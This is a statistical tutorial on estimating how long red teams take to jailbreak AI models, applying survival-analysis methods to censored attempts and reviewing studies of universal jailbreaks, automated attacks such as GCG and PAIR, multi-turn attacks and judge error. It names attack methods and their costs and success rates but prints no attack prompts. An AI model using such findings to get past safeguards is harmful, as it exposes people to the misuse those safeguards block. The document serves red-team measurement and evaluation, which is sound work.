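# Estimating Time-to-Break from a Few Red-Team Attempts

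## Time-to-break as a random quantity

A red team is a group of people or programs that an organisation uses to test a system by attacking it. Most red teams report a list of the weaknesses they found, but a test can also measure how much effort one attacker spends before the first success. This effort is called the time-to-break when measured in hours or queries, and the cost-to-break when measured in money. It is hard to estimate because there are few attackers and some run out of time before they succeed. Medical researchers have long dealt with the same gap in their data, since a study usually ends with some patients still alive. Their methods are called survival analysis, and much of the theory also applies to red teaming.

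The eight-attacker example, an invented test, shows why it is difficult to say how long a system withstands attack. Eight attackers each get up to 40 hours against the same system. Four break it, after 4, 11, 19 and 33 hours. One withdraws at 25 hours without breaking it, and the other three work the full 40 hours and also fail.

### Two averages that mislead

The quickest estimate is the average time of the four successes, which is 16.75 hours. This leaves out the half of the attackers who failed to break the system. It also depends on when the testers stopped the attempts. If they had stopped everyone at 20 hours, the average would have been 11.3 hours, and with a 10-hour limit it would have been 4 hours. A shorter test makes the same system look weaker, and no system could score above 40 hours in this test because that was the time limit.

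Including the other four attackers, with their stopping times treated as break times, gives an average of 26.5 hours. This is a lower bound, because the one who withdrew at 25 hours and the three who reached 40 would each have needed longer, by an unknown amount. The average over all eight would be 58 hours if each of the four needed 100 hours and 508 if each needed 1,000, and the data don't favour either assumption.

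Suppose instead that all eight attackers reach 40 hours without succeeding (the no-break variant of the example). There are then no successes to average, and counting stops as breaks gives an average of 40 hours, which is the limit the testers set in advance.

### Attempts, exposure, survival and hazard

A *break* is the outcome the attacker is trying to achieve, which the testers define before the test begins. An *attempt* is one attacker's whole effort against one system, which either ends in a break or stops without one. In the example, four of the eight attempts ended in a break.

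The four attempts that ended in a stop are *censored*, meaning we know only that the time-to-break exceeds the effort spent, which was 25 hours for one attacker and 40 for the other three. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, lists the ways this happens to patients: the study closes before the event, the patient is lost to follow-up, or a different event makes further follow-up impossible. The three attackers who reached 40 hours are like patients who are still well when the study closes, and the one who withdrew is like a patient lost to follow-up.

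*Exposure* is the total effort that all attackers spend, whether or not they succeed. Here it is 4 + 11 + 19 + 33 + 25 + 40 + 40 + 40 = 212 hours, and in the no-break variant it is 320 hours. Exposure is easy to add up if attackers record their hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a long red-teaming exercise against an AI model's safeguards, had to reconstruct it. The paper divided time into equal slots, counted a red teamer as active in any slot with at least one query, and chose the slot length that best matched the hours red teamers had reported in a survey. People may overstate their own hours, as the paper acknowledges, and overstated exposure makes the system seem harder to break than it is.

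Write *T* for the time-to-break of an attacker whose result nobody knows yet. The *survival function* is the probability that the system is still unbroken after this attacker has spent effort *t*:

S(t) = P(T > t)

S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. In the example, seven of the eight attackers were still without a break at 10 hours, so the estimate of S(10) is 7/8, or 0.875. By 20 hours the estimate falls to 5/8. Past 25 hours simple counting no longer works, because nobody knows whether the attacker who withdrew would have succeeded by, for example, hour 35. At 40 hours the fraction still without a break would have been 3/8 or 4/8, depending on whether that attacker would have succeeded by then.

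The *hazard* is the rate of breaking at effort *t*, given no break before *t*:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the probability density of *T*, the rate at which S(t) is falling. Either function determines the other, as Clark and colleagues note, but they are useful for different things. Survival accumulates everything up to *t*, while hazard concerns only the attackers who are still trying and their chances in the next hour. A rough hazard for a stretch of the test is the number of breaks in that stretch divided by the effort attackers spent in it:

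| Stretch of the test | Attackers at its start | Hours spent in it | Breaks | Breaks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 hours | 8 | 74 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 10 to 20 hours | 7 | 60 | 2 | 0.033 |
| 20 to 40 hours | 5 | 78 | 1 | 0.013 |

Each row has only one or two breaks, so the apparent rise and fall in the rate means very little. Moving a single break to another row would change the pattern.

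Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, took these definitions from reliability engineering, where *T* is usually the running time until a machine or program fails. They replaced running time with the attacker's effort. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, but that is not evidence that it is strong.

### Why the same system breaks at different times

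The eight attackers faced the same unchanged system, but their results ranged from 4 hours to more than 40. Skill explains only part of this spread, because equally skilled attackers would also get different results. Littlewood and colleagues mention the simple case of an attacker who tries the possible passwords in random order without repeating any. If there are 1,000 passwords, the right one is equally likely to be at any position in that order. Among equally skilled attackers using this method, one in ten finishes within 100 guesses and one in ten needs more than 900.

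Real attackers choose their ideas deliberately rather than at random. Littlewood's group expects them to begin with whatever looks most promising for the effort. But attackers disagree about what looks promising, so the idea that works may be near the top of one person's list and far down another's. Attackers also learn from their failures, and some invent an attack that was on nobody's list at the start.

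AI models add another source of luck, since most deployed models produce their answers partly at random. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, gave 60 test prompts to each of three small language models, repeating each prompt unchanged until it produced a jailbreak (an answer the model's safeguards should have prevented) or had failed ten times. Of the 20 prompts about misinformation, only one succeeded against Meta's Llama 3.2, apparently on its seventh try, although neither the attacker nor the system had changed since the first.

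Attacks are deliberate acts, but Littlewood and colleagues argue that probability still applies because it describes what somebody does not know. The owner of a system does not know which attacks will come, and the attacker does not know which will work, so the two can reasonably hold different survival functions for the same system. This seems right, but it means that S(t) describes a system together with a population of attackers, and a different population would give a different curve. Littlewood and colleagues present their 1993 work as tentative. They leave open, for instance, whether S(t) falls to zero or whether some attackers would never succeed with any amount of effort.

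### Mean, median and low quantile

People who ask for "the" time-to-break may want any of several numbers. The *mean* is the average of *T* over all attackers, which equals the whole area under the survival function. It is the right number for totalling effort over many attacks, such as when an attacker is planning for a hundred similar targets. It is also the hardest to estimate from a short test, because much of the area may lie beyond the point where the test stopped. If even a small share of attackers would never succeed, the mean is infinite. Clark and colleagues report that medical studies seldom use the mean, because a few very long survival times raise it.

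The *median* is the effort by which half of all attackers succeed, where S(t) reaches 0.5. An attacker drawn at random from the population has an even chance of succeeding by then. In the example, the fourth break among the eight attackers came at 33 hours. The attacker who withdrew at 25 hours might have succeeded before hour 33, so the median for these eight lies between 25 and 33 hours, whatever would have happened to the others after hour 40.

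A defender usually has more use for a *low quantile*, such as the time by which 10% of attackers succeed, where S(t) = 0.9. If ten attackers work independently for that long, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The low quantile can also be far below the mean. Under the constant-hazard model, in which the chance of success in the next hour doesn't depend on past failures, a system with a mean of 100 hours has a median of 69 hours, and 10% of attackers succeed within about 10.5 hours.

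In a keynote talk, Sanders showed a requirement of this form, that a messaging system prevent 95% of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours, or S(12) ≥ 0.95. The system in the eight-attacker example would fall well short, since two of the eight had broken in by hour 11. Estimates of low quantiles are unreliable because they depend on few observations. The 10% point in the example is 4 hours, but it would have been 11 hours without one particular attacker.

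Looking only at successes distorts medians as easily as averages. Topol reports a median of two tries for both Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which would make the two models equally weak. But 90% of the prompts had not succeeded against Llama 3.2 after ten tries, so its median must be more than ten. For Phi-3 Mini, the survival function was 0.57 after five tries and 0.48 after ten, so the median is from six to ten. Topol describes the medians as read from the survival curves, but the published values fit a calculation over successful prompts only.

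### What a success rate leaves out

Many tests report only the percentage of attackers who succeeded within the budget, which in the example is 50% at 40 hours. This figure would be the same whether all four breaks came in the first hour or the last. Readers also can't use it to work out the percentage for another budget. For the same eight attackers, it would have been 12.5% with a limit of 10 hours and 37.5% with a limit of 20.

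The lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example has the same problem. The cancer came back in 81% of patients who had radiotherapy alone and in 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. These percentages do not show that the median time until it came back was 232 days in the first group and 402 in the second.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, make this complaint about tests of AI agents and propose a score that keeps the timing. Their automated attacker tries up to ten strategies for each harmful task. A success on the first strategy scores ten, a success on the tenth scores one, and a failure scores zero. The final score is the average over tasks. Two agents with equal success rates then get different scores if the attacker succeeds sooner against one of them. The score still depends on the maximum number of strategies, so it can't be used to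 compare tests with different limits.

### Where the idea comes from

Cryptographers were measuring ciphers by the work needed to break them long before AI red-teaming began. In the simplest cases, this work factor can be counted. There are 456,976 passwords of four letters, and the time to try them all depends only on the attacker's speed. Most systems are broken through a flaw that the attacker first has to find. Nobody can calculate from the design how long that search will take, so it has to be estimated from observation. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed up the 1993 proposal with two experiments on how to measure the effort that attacks take and the reward they bring. Engineers who protect industrial control systems developed their own version, called time-to-compromise. Testers of military and other systems have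 also borrowed from reliability engineering, and *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* mentions earlier cyber tests that used the mean time between failures.

A buyer of military AI needs to know whether an enemy who captures or gains access to the system is likely to have enough time to break it, and whether a more expensive safeguard adds days or only minutes to the time required. Few people are both expert at attacking AI models and cleared to work on a military one, so an estimate of time-to-break may have to rest on eight attempts or fewer.

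## What counts as a break, what effort is counted and why attempts end

Before the eight attackers in the example start work, the testers have to decide what counts as a break, how to measure effort and when an attempt ends. Different decisions would produce different data from the same eight people doing the same work. Statistical analysis can't correct a poor decision afterwards, because it starts from the recorded times.

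### Defining the break

The simplest break to define for an AI model is a single harmful answer, which Topol's test looked for. But someone planning a chemical attack or a long network intrusion needs many answers. Testers concerned about such attackers look for a *universal jailbreak*, one reusable input pattern that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once.

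Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set the threshold for success on "most" requests at 75%. They work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models, and they tried 1,500 attack patterns on leading models in five domains, including biology and cybersecurity. In the last round, they tried each surviving pattern on all 72 requests in a domain, 75% of which is 54. They give the threshold as both "greater than 75%" and "at least 75%", and a pattern with exactly 54 successes is a break only under the second wording.

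Timm and colleagues recalculated the cost of a break with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and the order of the models stayed the same. The choice of domain mattered more. Of 1,000 patterns assembled at random, 63 were universal against the model Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, but none were universal in biology, so a buyer concerned only with biological weapons would record no breaks from the same test.

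Suppose the four breaks in the eight-attacker example were universal jailbreaks. Each of those attackers must have obtained a first harmful answer no later than the universal jailbreak. If a single harmful answer had counted as a break, the four times would have been the same or shorter, and some of the four censored attempts would probably have ended in breaks too.

The testers also have to decide which moment counts as the time of the break. An attacker might find a pattern in hour 9 and need until hour 11 to confirm that it works reliably. The testers can use either the discovery or the confirmation, provided they do the same for every attacker. Timm and colleagues calculate that confirmation takes 103 requests, which gives an 80% chance of accepting a pattern whose real success rate is 85% and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose real rate is 75%.

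A military example is an image classifier that identifies vehicles in drone video. One wrong label in one frame resembles a single harmful answer. It matters little if the next frame corrects it, and the classifier will make some mistakes even when nobody is attacking. It is more useful to define a break as sustained misclassification. Testers might count a break only if the classifier labels a military vehicle as civilian in 90% of frames for 30 seconds, on three out of four approaches. These figures are invented, and real ones should depend on how long an operator takes to act on a label.

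The testers should also run the same trial with no attack, to see how often the condition occurs by itself. Timm and colleagues ran a similar check by sending their harmful requests without a jailbreak. The models refused almost all the chemistry and explosives requests, even though the expert reviewers had partly disagreed about how harmful those requests were.

### Hours, queries and money

Person-hours suit human attackers, and the eight-attacker example uses them. A defender who plans to replace a safeguard every month may care more about calendar time. If all eight attackers start together, the first break comes after 4 hours of calendar time, when they have spent 32 person-hours in total. Converting between the two requires knowing how many people worked at once.

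Queries are easier to count, especially when a program does the attacking. The safety startup Gray Swan counts them in its public tracker, with a limit of 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, hidden instructions within that limit compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

A query can be a lone prompt or one turn in a long conversation, and this can change which model looks stronger. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models by the network company Cisco. Anthropic's Claude models did best against single prompts, which succeeded at rates in the low single digits, but 11% to 16% of conversations succeeded against them. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts, but only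 about 8% of conversations succeeded against it, the lowest rate of the 15. A conversation that opens with the same prompt should succeed at least as often as the prompt alone, so the two tests presumably used different attacks as well as different lengths.

Measuring effort in money puts salaries and computing charges on one scale, but the figure depends on current prices and on how carefully the attacker spends. Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 costs $102 if the attacker first tries each pattern on eight requests and drops the unpromising ones, and $719 if the attacker tests every pattern in full.

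### Computation as a unit

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires, which does not change with prices or hardware speed. A model with *N* parameters performs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens (pieces of words). The total includes the operations of the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the automated judge that checks each answer.

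The experiments tested three automated attacks on ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from two public benchmarks, one with 200 requests and the other with 100. Each trial ended at the first success or after ten queries. JailBroken, which needs the least compute, uses ready-made templates. PAIR uses a second model to revise the request, and GCG evaluates 128 candidates at every step. On the least protected model, all three attacks succeeded every time within ten queries, so the success rate at ten queries doesn't show how much they differ in compute. Reaching a 50% success rate on that model took 9.2 TFLOPs (trillions of operations) with JailBroken and 59.3 with GCG.

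For a limit of λ queries, let R(λ) be the share of trials that succeed within the limit, and C(λ) the average computation per trial up to then. The *risk-compute curve* plots R against C as the limit rises. Its main summary is the compute-to-50%-risk:

C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

This figure differs from the median cost-to-break, though the two are easy to confuse. C(λ) is an average over all trials, including those that succeeded early and then used no more effort. In the eight-attacker example, half the attackers had succeeded by hour 33 if the one who withdrew counts as a failure. By then the eight had spent a total of 191 hours, so the equivalent of C@0.5 would be 23.9 hours, well below the median of 33.

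The results for GCG on the larger benchmark include a case where queries and computation rank two models differently:

| Target model | Success within ten queries | C@0.5 in TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 189.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | ∞ |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 31% | ∞ |
| Qwen3-8B, using attacks prepared on a smaller model | 15% | ∞ |

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which had extra safety training, is slightly stronger than Qwen2.5-7B when measured by success within ten queries, but much weaker when measured by computation, since GCG reached 50% with less than half the effort. Most of this gap comes from size, because each step against a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 1.75 times as much computation as one against a model with 4 billion. The order also reversed on the smaller benchmark. Whether size counts as protection depends on who runs the model. An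 attacker who runs it on their own hardware has to supply the extra computation, while one who uses it over the internet pays whatever the provider charges.

The infinity sign means that the success rate never reached 50% within ten queries. Final success rates in these cases ranged from 15% to 42%, the highest being PAIR's result on Tulu3-8B-SFT. JailBroken reached exactly 50% on that model, so it has a finite value of 52.4 TFLOPs, but slightly fewer successes would have made it infinite too. No trial went beyond ten queries, so nobody knows whether more effort would have reached 50%. A better entry would be "more than" the computation used by the tenth query, together with the success rate at that point. The infinity entry also omits the lower quantiles, even though an attack that succeeds 42% of the time must have passed 10% within the ten queries.

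Ehghaghi and colleagues partly make up for this with a second measure, the risk gained per unit of computation, which stays finite. On Tulu3-8B-SFT, where both GCG and PAIR scored infinity on the first measure, the second was seven times as high for PAIR as for GCG.

Several of their published totals seem to leave out the judge's compute, so the absolute figures call for some caution. By their own formula, the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, should use about 29 TFLOPs to read the 1,800 or more tokens it receives for each answer, but those totals are below 10.

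### Preparation and reused attacks

Attackers rarely start with nothing. Suppose the attacker who succeeded after 4 hours had used an attack pattern that took 30 hours to find on another system. The time-to-break is then 4 hours for an attacker who already has the pattern and 34 hours for one who must find it first. Testers can report both figures only if they record the earlier work separately, rather than leaving it out or adding it to the attack time without a note.

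Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its draft scale for jailbreak severity. One score covers how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, and another covers the effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that took specialists months to find would score low for ease of discovery, but might take minutes to use once it is published.

Timm and colleagues' dollar estimates leave out most preparation because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the estimates to compare models rather than as actual prices. Some preparation is quick, though. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding the building blocks of some successful attacks takes about fifteen minutes. Assembling and testing them would take longer.

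A count of queries to the target can leave out all of the attacker's preparation. In the last row of the table above, the attacker did the demanding work on a model one-sixteenth the size of the target, then tried the results on the target. The target's owner would see at most ten queries. When the same preparation works against several systems, the estimate for the first should include all of that effort and the estimates for the others very little of it.

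### Why an attempt stops

A time limit fixed in advance doesn't depend on how an attempt is going. The three attackers who reached 40 hours had to stop whether they were close to a break or out of ideas, so we learn only that they had not succeeded by then.

The usual methods for censored attempts assume that, among attackers without a break at a given hour, those who stop would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who continue. Statisticians call a stop *informative* when this assumption fails, because the stop then carries information about the unobserved break time.

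The attacker who withdrew at 25 hours could be a case of either kind. If the reason was illness, it is reasonable to assume that this attacker had the same prospects as the four who were still working. If the attacker left because nothing was succeeding, their prospects were probably worse. If a manager moved them to more urgent work, they may have been closer to a break than the others, because managers tend to pick their best people for such work.

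When discouraged attackers quit, a system looks weaker than it is, and the error can be large. Suppose the three attackers in the example who reached 40 hours had instead given up at hour 25, along with the one who withdrew. Only one attacker would have been working after hour 25, and that attacker succeeded at hour 33. An analyst who assumed that the four who quit had the same prospects as the one who continued would conclude that every attacker succeeds by hour 33. In the original data, three of those four worked to hour 40 without breaking the system.

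The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a manager had reassigned one attacker just before they succeeded at hour 33, the data would contain no breaks after hour 19. The estimated share of attempts without a break at 40 hours would then be 5/8, when the true share was at most 4/8.

An analyst can't tell from the recorded times which of these happened, because checking would require the missing break times. The testers can write down the reason for each stop when it happens, and ask all attackers at regular intervals how much progress they think they are making. It also helps to pay attackers for the full period whether or not they expect to succeed.

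A rule for giving up is less harmful when it depends only on recorded results. Timm and colleagues dropped any pattern that succeeded on fewer than four of its first eight requests in a domain. This is quitting for lack of progress, but the rule and the results are both on record, so anyone can calculate how often the rule would drop a good pattern. A pattern with a real success rate of 75% would be dropped about 3% of the time. No similar calculation is possible when a person stops because they feel stuck.

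### When the judge is wrong

An attempt can also end wrongly because the result is misjudged. If the judge had missed the break at 33 hours and the attacker had worked on to hour 40 without another, the attempt would have been recorded as censored, and the example would have three breaks instead of four and an exposure of 219 hours instead of 212. A false alarm records a break that did not happen, and may also stop an attacker who would have had a real break later.

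Timm and colleagues measured the error rates of their automated judge. The judge scores every response for compliance, relevance to the original request and harmful content, and counts a success only if all three scores are high enough. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. After a second review, the judge had missed 58 of 246 successful responses (24%) and wrongly counted 8 of 354 unsuccessful ones (2%) as successful. The second review covered only the 84 responses on which judge and human had disagreed, so it could only lower the judge's error counts and could not find mistakes that both had made.

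The 24% also depends on how the sample was composed. All the successful responses came from two weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and the judge had flagged about half of the sampled responses from these models. Of the 206 it had not flagged, 58 (28%) were actually successes. In a large run, most responses may be unflagged. If the judge flagged 100 of 1,000 responses, and the other 900 resembled the unflagged ones in the sample, it would miss about 250 successes and catch at most 100.

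The judge's miss rate is unknown for the stronger models. The human labels initially counted five GPT-5.5 responses as successful, all of which the judge had missed, but the second review reclassified them as failures. The final table therefore has no successes from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 that the judge could have missed. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect comparisons between models, but their data can support this only for the two models with successes to check. A miss would matter most on the strongest models, where a single universal jailbreak would overturn the finding that there were none.

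The judge's miss rate is 24% per response, but the share of universal jailbreaks it misses depends on how those misses are spread across the 72 requests. If they were spread evenly, a pattern that really worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, and would usually fall short of the 75% mark. To reach that mark on average, it would have to work on about 98%. A pattern with a real success rate of 75% would also fail the earlier first screen about 21% of the time instead of 3%.

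However, the misses may well be uneven. The judge missed 33% of successes in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, and it may also miss more for some patterns than for others. Of the 500 patterns an experienced red-teamer put together, 385 passed as universal on Grok 4.5, which would be surprising if each had needed a real success rate near 98%. Wrong flags matter less here, because a useless pattern would need 54 of them to pass.

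Wrong flags distort results far more when a single flagged answer ends the attempt. With a 2% chance of a wrong flag on each response, a system that never breaks would still appear to break in about one in five attempts of ten queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues stop at the first flagged answer, and they list the reliability of their judge among the study's limitations. In one of their examples, the original request was for help downloading pirated files undetected, but the answer counted as a success was a guide to sharing open-source software. That answer would probably have failed FAR.AI's relevance test, because it no longer served the original goal.

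In a test with only eight attackers, people can check every claimed break by hand. To find missed breaks, they also have to read the records of the unsuccessful attempts, which takes longer because those attempts are often the longest.

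## Estimating time-to-break when some attempts fail

Four of the eight recorded times in the example are breaks, and the other four are only lower limits on the time to break. Two standard methods can use both kinds. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival function step by step, without assuming anything about how the hazard changes. The constant-hazard model assumes that the hazard never changes, so the hazard is the only number to estimate. With eight attackers, both methods need only a few lines of arithmetic.

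### Kaplan-Meier by hand

Simple counting fails after hour 25, when one attacker withdraws. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier solved this problem in 1958 by treating survival as a series of steps. An attacker without a break at 33 hours must have got past hour 4, then hour 11, then hours 19 and 33. The attackers still working at each of those times give an estimate of the chance of getting past it, and multiplying these chances gives the survival function:

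S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over every break time tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of breaks at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of attackers still working just before it.

| Hour | Still working just before | What happens | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | break | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 11 | 7 | break | 6/7 | 0.750 |
| 19 | 6 | break | 5/6 | 0.625 |
| 25 | 5 | one withdraws | none | 0.625 |
| 33 | 4 | break | 3/4 | 0.469 |
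| 40 | 3 | time limit | none | 0.469 |

The attacker who withdrew counts as still working at hours 4, 11 and 19, but not at hour 33. Equivalently, each attacker starts with a weight of 1/8. When one leaves at hour 25, the four who remain split that attacker's weight equally, so each carries 5/32, or 0.156. The break at hour 33 therefore lowers the curve by 0.156 instead of 0.125. This step relies on the assumption that the stop was not informative, because it treats the attacker who left as an average of the four who stayed.

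The estimated median is 33 hours, when the curve first reaches 0.5 or less. The curve then stays at 0.469 until it ends at hour 40, so we can't use it to estimate the mean or the time by which 60% of attackers succeed.

*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, an introduction for researchers who study joint replacements, contrasts Kaplan-Meier with the older life table, in which the analyst chooses the time intervals. Kaplan-Meier uses the times of the breaks to set the intervals, so the result doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of intervals, as it did in the earlier table of hazards.

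### How uncertain the curve is

The eight attackers are a sample from a larger population, and another eight would have produced another curve. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that contains the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The usual interval for a Kaplan-Meier curve starts from Greenwood's formula for the standard error:

SE = S(t) × √( Σ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) )

At 33 hours the sum is 1/56 + 1/42 + 1/30 + 1/12 = 0.158. Its square root is 0.398, and multiplying by 0.469 gives a standard error of 0.19. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 0.10 to 0.83. The last term contributes more than half of the sum because only four attackers were still working by then. The data are compatible with anywhere from about a tenth to about four-fifths of attackers failing to break the system within 33 hours.

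Even this wide interval is unreliable. The calculation assumes the estimate follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, which is reasonable only after many breaks. At 4 hours it gives a range from 0.65 to 1.10, although no probability can exceed 1. Talokar's group avoids impossible values by calculating the limits on a logarithmic scale and converting them back. In the example, this gives 0.39 to 0.98 at 4 hours and 0.12 to 0.76 at 33 hours, but the method still relies on the normal approximation.

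The approximation is worst when most attackers have not yet succeeded. Suppose 90% of the population would go ten hours without a break. In a sample of eight, there is a 43% chance that nobody succeeds by then, in which case Greenwood's standard error is zero and the "interval" is the single value 1. Across all possible outcomes, the 95% interval contains the true value only 56% of the time. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* also warns that Greenwood's method underestimates the variance. It offers an alternative that uses an "effective" sample size, which at 33 hours is 3/0.469, or 6.4 attackers. This raises the standard error from 0.187 to 0.197.

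*Pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution with small samples* (Fay, Brittain and Proschan, 2013) proposes a method that doesn't use the normal approximation. Each attacker's break time corresponds to a true value of the survival function, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the system. The earliest break among eight attackers has the highest of eight such values, and that highest value exactly follows a beta distribution, written Beta(8, 1). With seven attackers left, the value at the next break is the previous value multiplied by a draw from Beta(7, 1), and so on.

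In the example, four breaks have occurred by hour 33, with 8, 7, 6 and 4 attackers working just before them. The *beta product* interval uses a Beta(n, 1) variable for each break, where n is the number of attackers working just before it. The upper limit is the 97.5% point of the product of these four variables. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of the product with one more factor, Beta(3, 1), because a fifth break might have come immediately afterwards. The interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.83.

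That is almost the same as Greenwood's interval, which does best when the estimate is near 0.5. At 4 hours they differ much more. The beta product interval is 0.47 to 0.997, and Greenwood's is 0.65 to 1.10. According to Fay's announcement of the software, *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution*, the older methods are weakest at the lower limit, especially late in the curve and with few events. A lower limit that is too high makes a system look safer than the data justify. The beta product method guarantees its coverage when no attempts are censored and for one particular pattern of stops. For other stops unrelated to the break times, the evidence for its coverage comes from simulations. The guarantee can make the intervals wider than necessary, and Fay later added a "mid-p" option with coverage closer to 95%.

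The software, available on CRAN as the R package *bpcp*, also calculates confidence intervals for the median. In the example, the interval has a lower limit of 4 hours and no upper limit. Anyone who reports the median as 33 hours should therefore add that the data do not rule out a median of 4 hours or 400 hours.

Each of these intervals applies to one time that the analyst chose before seeing the data, so together they don't enclose the whole curve with 95% confidence. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* describes a simulation of 1,000 runs, each with 200 survival times, in which the true curve stayed entirely inside the 95% limits in only 38.8% of runs. Testers who care about the result at 24 hours should name that time in the test plan rather than later pick the time at which the curve looks best.

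### The attacker who withdrew

Kaplan-Meier gives the attacker who withdrew at 25 hours a one-in-four chance of a break by hour 33, because one of the four who stayed had a break by then. Nobody can check this figure, but its effect on S(33) is limited. S(33) would be 3/8 (0.375) if the attacker was about to succeed, and 4/8 (0.5) if they would have gone the full 40 hours without a break. The estimate of 0.469 lies between the two.

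These bounds need no assumption about why the attacker left, and they are narrow compared with the confidence interval. The exact intervals for three out of eight and four out of eight together cover 0.09 to 0.84, which is hardly wider than the beta product interval, so it isn't worth debating why one attacker left this test. The reasons for leaving would matter more if all four unsuccessful attackers had quit at hour 25, because S(33) could then be anything from 0 to 0.5.

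### Kaplan-Meier on three language models

Topol applied Kaplan-Meier to the repeated-prompt tests of Llama 3.2, Phi-3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Time is measured in tries, each in a fresh conversation, and each of the 60 prompts takes the place of an attacker. Every prompt that never succeeded was tried all ten times, so Kaplan-Meier gives the same values as simple counting. Within ten tries, 6 prompts succeeded against Llama 3.2, 4 against Qwen 3 and 31 against Phi-3 Mini.

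Topol uses the log-rank test to compare two models. At each try, the test compares the number of breaks on each model with the number expected if both had the same hazard. The differences between Phi-3 Mini and the other two models are far larger than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). The difference between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 could be due to chance (p = 0.48), as one would expect with only ten breaks across the two models.

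Tries of the same prompt should be independent, because each conversation starts afresh, but the prompts themselves vary in difficulty. Topol took 20 prompts from each of three categories, and 16 of the misinformation prompts succeeded against Phi-3 Mini, compared with 5 of those about illegal activities. The overall result for Phi-3 Mini therefore depends on the mix of categories. The log-rank test also treats the three models' results as separate samples, although all three models faced the same 60 prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would account for some prompts being easier on every model, and might reveal differences between them that the log-rank test can't detect.

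The automated judge is a bigger worry for the two stronger models. In a separate check, it disagreed with human labels on 17% of 749 answers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of answers, those errors alone would produce about six apparent breaks in 60 prompts, as many as Llama 3.2 had.

### Exposure divided by breaks

The constant-hazard model describes the curve with one rate, λ, the chance of a break per hour for an attacker who has not yet had one. The survival function is S(t) = e^(−λt), and the mean time-to-break is 1/λ. The analyst estimates λ by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable.

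An attacker who succeeded at 4 hours contributes the probability density at that time, λe^(−4λ). One who stopped at 40 hours contributes the probability of lasting that long, e^(−40λ). Multiplying the contributions of all eight attackers gives the likelihood:

L(λ) = λ⁴ e^(−212λ)

The individual times have disappeared, leaving only the four breaks and the exposure of 212 hours. The logarithm of the likelihood is 4 ln λ − 212λ, and its slope, 4/λ − 212, is zero when λ = 4/212. The estimated mean time-to-break is therefore

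212 / 4 = 53 hours

The estimate is total exposure divided by the number of breaks. Unsuccessful attackers affect it greatly, since the three who reached 40 hours without a break account for 120 of the 212 hours. The doubtful withdrawal has a moderate effect. The estimate would be 212/5, or 42 hours, if that attacker was about to succeed, and 227/4, or 57 hours, if they would have reached hour 40 without a break.

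The model's estimates are fairly close to Kaplan-Meier's within the test period. The model puts S(33) at 0.54 instead of 0.469, and the median at 37 hours instead of 33. It also gives estimates where Kaplan-Meier gives none, such as a 15% chance that an attacker still has no break at 100 hours. That figure comes from the model's assumption, because nobody worked for 100 hours.

### Why the number of breaks decides the precision

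If the hazard is constant, the chance of a break depends only on the total exposure. Eight attackers working for an hour each have the same chance of a break as one attacker working for eight hours. The exposure between successive breaks therefore has the same distribution for any number of attackers. If the test stops at the d-th break with total exposure E, and m is the true mean time-to-break, then 2E/m follows a chi-square distribution with 2d degrees of freedom.

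The example ran past its fourth break, until a time limit. The usual adjustment adds two degrees of freedom at the lower limit, because a fifth break might have been about to happen:

lower limit = 2 × 212 / 20.48 = 21 hours

upper limit = 2 × 212 / 2.18 = 195 hours

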